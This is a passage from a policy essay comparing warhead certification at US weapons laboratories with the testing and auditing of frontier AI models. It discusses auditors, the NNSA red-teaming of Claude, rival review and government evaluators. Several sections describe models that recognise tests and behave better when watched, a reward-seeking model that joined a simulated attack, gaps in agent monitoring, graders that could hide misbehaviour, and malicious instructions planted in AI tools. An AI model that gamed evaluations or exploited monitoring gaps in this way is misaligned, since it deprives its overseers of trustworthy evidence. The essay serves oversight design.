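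In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators stationed inside AI companies. It would also let the government block dangerous training, and would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

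The waiting period would address the rush that Robinson described, since no company could gain on its rivals by cutting the assessment short. But Amodei is proposing rules for an industry in which his company is a leader. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Anthropic already has METR working inside the company, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them. That is a reason to examine the details, and perhaps to exempt small developers, but not a reason to reject outside testing.

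Any of these schemes would still need rules for who picks the auditor and who pays. If each developer hires its own auditor, it can favour firms known for leniency, as factories in Gujarat could before the auditing experiment there. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all developers. The list would be short at first, because few people are qualified to do the work and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

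## How far does the comparison between weapons laboratories and AI developers hold?

Many of the people qualified to audit an AI developer have worked for one, just as most people who can judge a warhead have worked for a weapons laboratory. But weapons laboratories and AI developers differ in what they gain from bad news, how fast they change their products and how soon anyone finds out they were wrong, so a check that suits warheads may work better or worse for AI.

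### Published comparisons

Writers on AI policy often use nuclear history but rarely discuss warhead certification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the invention of the bomb, rivalry between states, international bodies and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic rules draw mainly on nuclear power and other regulated industries. Hatz describes none on how the weapons laboratories judge their own warheads.

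In February 2026, more than 60 specialists discussed the analogy in Washington and found it "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They noted that governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development. In a paper for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned of incentives to "cut corners on certification and testing" of AI, but did not discuss how the weapons laboratories handle similar incentives.

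*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts the risk thresholds that society accepted from Cold War nuclear analysis with those that AI companies and safety groups now promote for themselves. The contrast also applies to warhead certification. The military writes the requirements that a laboratory must certify its warheads meet, although the government can relax them. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own threshold for biological weapons and later reworded it.

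*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI as the United States treats nuclear materials and weapons systems, with independent examiners verifying the safeguards. The warhead programme has less independent review than this implies, because the builder makes the main technical judgement and most of the reviewers work, or used to work, in the same weapons complex.

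None of these works sets the two systems side by side, so the following comparison is original.

| Point | Weapons laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The military | Mostly the developer |
| What the judge has to show | The warhead will work when needed and will not explode by accident | The model will not cause or enable a catastrophe |
| What bad news brings | Embarrassment, but perhaps more money | Delay and lost sales |
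| How long a product lasts | Decades | Months |
| How the product responds to a test | As it would in use | Perhaps differently from how it would in use |
| When a mistake comes to light | Perhaps never | Often soon after release |
| Who can call the judge to account | One government customer, under a statute | Customers, investors and regulators, under new and partial laws |

### Knowledge, secrecy and the missing test

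An AI developer, like a weapons laboratory, has records and experts that nobody else has. Outside testers often share one connection to a new model, with capped use, so they can't finish large evaluations before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Weapons laboratories and AI developers have different reasons for secrecy. Warhead data could help another country build a weapon. Some of AI developers' secrets, such as ways around their safeguards, are dangerous in the same way, but developers keep many others mainly to protect themselves from competitors. A law could require them to show these commercial secrets to an auditor with much less danger to the public.

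Neither institution can test the full danger directly, so both extrapolate from substitutes such as mock primaries and harmless viruses. The laboratories can check their calculations against more than a thousand old nuclear tests, while developers have no record of AI-caused catastrophes to check theirs against. The developers' claim that a model can't help with a weapon is also harder to prove. One successful explosion shows that a warhead design can work, but a model that fails to help may have failed only because the tester asked badly.

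Other dangers are easier to test. A model's attempt to break into a practice network has a clear result, as does a bench test of a fuze. Outsiders can also test a released model. GAO audited the weapons laboratories' procedures but never recalculated how a warhead would perform, whereas it tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini itself in 2026. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported the result.

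### Weapons experts examine an AI model

An AI developer usually knows the most about its own model, but nuclear weapons are an exception because the government holds much of the knowledge needed to judge whether an answer would help someone make a bomb. In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

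After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The company wrote artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and was 96.2% accurate overall.

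These figures allow a rough estimate of how searching the test was. The classifier made all its mistakes on worrying prompts, missing 5.2% of them, and these misses were 3.8% of the whole test. If h is the share of prompts that were worrying:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h = 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. If the test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a good chance of passing all 80:

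0.99⁸⁰ = 0.45, or 45%

The perfect score was therefore weak evidence that false alarms would be rare. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

The arrangement let a company use secret expertise without seeing most of the secrets, and it could work for other dangers that governments understand better than developers do. But Anthropic's account covers how well the classifier performed, not what NNSA's red team learned about the models.

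NNSA was also less detached than an auditor should be, because it helped to design the safeguard whose results it checked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants warned against letting one organisation both support a developer and audit the same model. The weapons complex is also a customer. Anthropic has introduced Claude at Livermore, and all three weapons laboratories are bringing AI into their work, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. A customer wants to know about faults, but may not want to lose a useful product. This stake is much weaker than the developer's, since NNSA earns nothing when Anthropic sells a model.

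### What a warning is worth

A weapons laboratory can gain by reassuring people about its warheads or by raising alarm about them. An AI developer about to release a model gains mostly by reassuring people, because it could lose months of sales if it found the model seriously dangerous. A developer's report that its own model is dangerous is therefore usually stronger evidence than a laboratory's general warning that its warheads are ageing.

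The comparison is complicated because a developer also wants people to believe that its model is powerful, and a warning about a dangerous ability advertises that power. A laboratory benefits most from saying that its warheads are sound now but will need funding later, whereas a developer would rather say that its new model is extremely capable and safe enough to sell. Reviewers should therefore look hardest at the claim that such a capable model is safe. Developers can also benefit from general alarm about AI if it leads to rules that burden their smaller competitors, but this gives them no reason to exaggerate the faults of a model they want to release soon.

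The harm also falls on different people. A dud warhead hurts the military that ordered it, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought the model, so pressure from customers protects them less.

### Twelve models in one warhead cycle

Anthropic would release 12 frontier models during one 14-month stockpile assessment if it kept up the pace of its three releases in the autumn of 2026.

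A warhead's certification can stand for decades because the design hardly changes, but approval of an AI model should lapse whenever the developer changes something important. For example, Anthropic's decision in August to block far fewer biology requests changed what the public could do with a model the company had already assessed.

AI developers replace their models quickly, which leaves less time for each review. But testers can run old tests on each new model to see what has changed, and they can repeat an exercise hundreds of times in a day, whereas a warhead engineer may wait years for one important experiment.

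### A product that can recognise a test

Unlike a warhead that engineers take from the stockpile, an AI model might perform better because it is being watched. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it was under evaluation rose from 2% early in one stage of training to more than 20% later, according to research cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

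If an AI model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the tests it detects will all overstate how well it behaves. Averaging many runs reduces random error but does not remove this bias. A flaw in a weapons laboratory's computer simulation can also bias every result in the same direction, but the warhead does not become better at hiding the flaw, as an AI model might.

Bad behaviour can also appear during training and then stop being visible, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one. They mention an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which pursued high scores from its graders. The company's automated tests found no severe misalignment in it, but it readily joined a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

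The laboratories choose warheads at random for inspection, which suggests a partial remedy for the problem of AI models suspecting that they are being tested. Evaluators could read a random sample of a model's real conversations, with protection for users' privacy. The model would have less reason to suspect a test because none of these conversations would be tests.

### When failures become visible

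Ordinary use provides evidence about AI that nobody has about a warhead. Suppose that a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, and that reviewers recognise every case they see. The chance of finding at least one case in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Conversations examined | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99% |

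A careful test before release might cover the first row, while a popular model would quickly reach the last row. Some failures also depend on attackers who appear only after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a security company, that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025.

This feedback reveals common, minor faults much better than rare, terrible ones. A person who gets useful help with a weapon will not complain to the developer, and the first sign could be an attack. The public also doesn't see the models that developers keep for their own use. For the gravest dangers, developers are therefore closer to the weapons laboratories' position than one would expect from their millions of users.

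### Would rival review work?

The government owns both Los Alamos and Livermore, so it can make them open their records to each other for review. Their rivalry makes the reviews sharper. One person quoted in the Washington Monthly said they would go to Livermore to hear what was wrong with an X-ray facility at Los Alamos. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least as much reason to find each other's faults, but neither would willingly let a competitor's staff study its training methods.

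AI developers could exchange tests instead of people. OpenAI could write a secret test, and a neutral evaluator could run it on an unreleased Anthropic model and publish the result. The evaluator would not show Anthropic the questions in advance or give OpenAI access to the model. A law would probably have to require this, since the two companies' tests of each other's models in 2025 were voluntary.

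Separate tools matter as much as separate people. Developers often use their own models to grade other models during training. Charnock and colleagues warn that these graders can be systematically biased and might even help the graded model conceal misbehaviour. The weapons laboratories run a similar risk when they share a computer code. Using a competitor's model as the grader would reduce the risk for AI developers but not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

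### Would red teams and signed letters work?

AI developers already use red teams, but usually to attack the product. A warhead red team instead attacks the laboratory's argument that the warhead is sound. An AI red team doing the same would ask, for example, why the developer considers a given test score safe.

An AI red team could be stronger than the one at Los Alamos, which has no budget for experiments. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found that a bug had left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

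AI red teams therefore need more time, fuller access, and someone to report to besides the executive who wants to launch the model. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text, though the developer could remove sensitive information, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or a similar body. This would be better than the arrangement for warheads, where the red team reports to the director under review.

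Before each release, the person in charge of safety at an AI developer could sign a letter stating whether the evidence supports the release. The company would have to deliver the letter unaltered to its board and a government agency. This would cost the company almost nothing. The signatory would need legal protection from dismissal, much as the laboratory directors have legal protection from retaliation. The agency would need enough expertise to understand the letter and the power to act on it.

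The wording of the question would matter too. If a safety chief had to say only whether a model had crossed the company's own threshold, the question would be as narrow as the nuclear testing question that the Foster panel criticised. A better letter would also state which result would have changed the decision and what dissenting staff had said.

### Who could judge on behalf of the user?

The Commander of Strategic Command judges the warheads separately because the military would have to rely on them. A hospital, bank or defence ministry could likewise make its own judgement of an AI model, since it would know its own needs and could test the model together with the staff who would use it. Participants in the Washington meeting thought this more promising than a general certificate, because models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at another.

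Ordinary users and bystanders can't do this work, so a government has to judge for them, and the United States has begun to try. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). An executive order then created a secret assessment of models' hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, but developers who take part must give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before anyone else outside the company receives them.

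Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement and proposes federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers' money. That would remove the commercial conflict but would not guarantee impartiality, since the three weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres and still have a stake in their own programmes.

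A government tester also needs enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI's evaluations compulsory. Under that proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Commander of Strategic Command can't withdraw a warhead himself either, but his report goes to the President, who can. An AI tester likewise wouldn't need a veto if its report had to go, before the model went on sale, to an official who could block the release.
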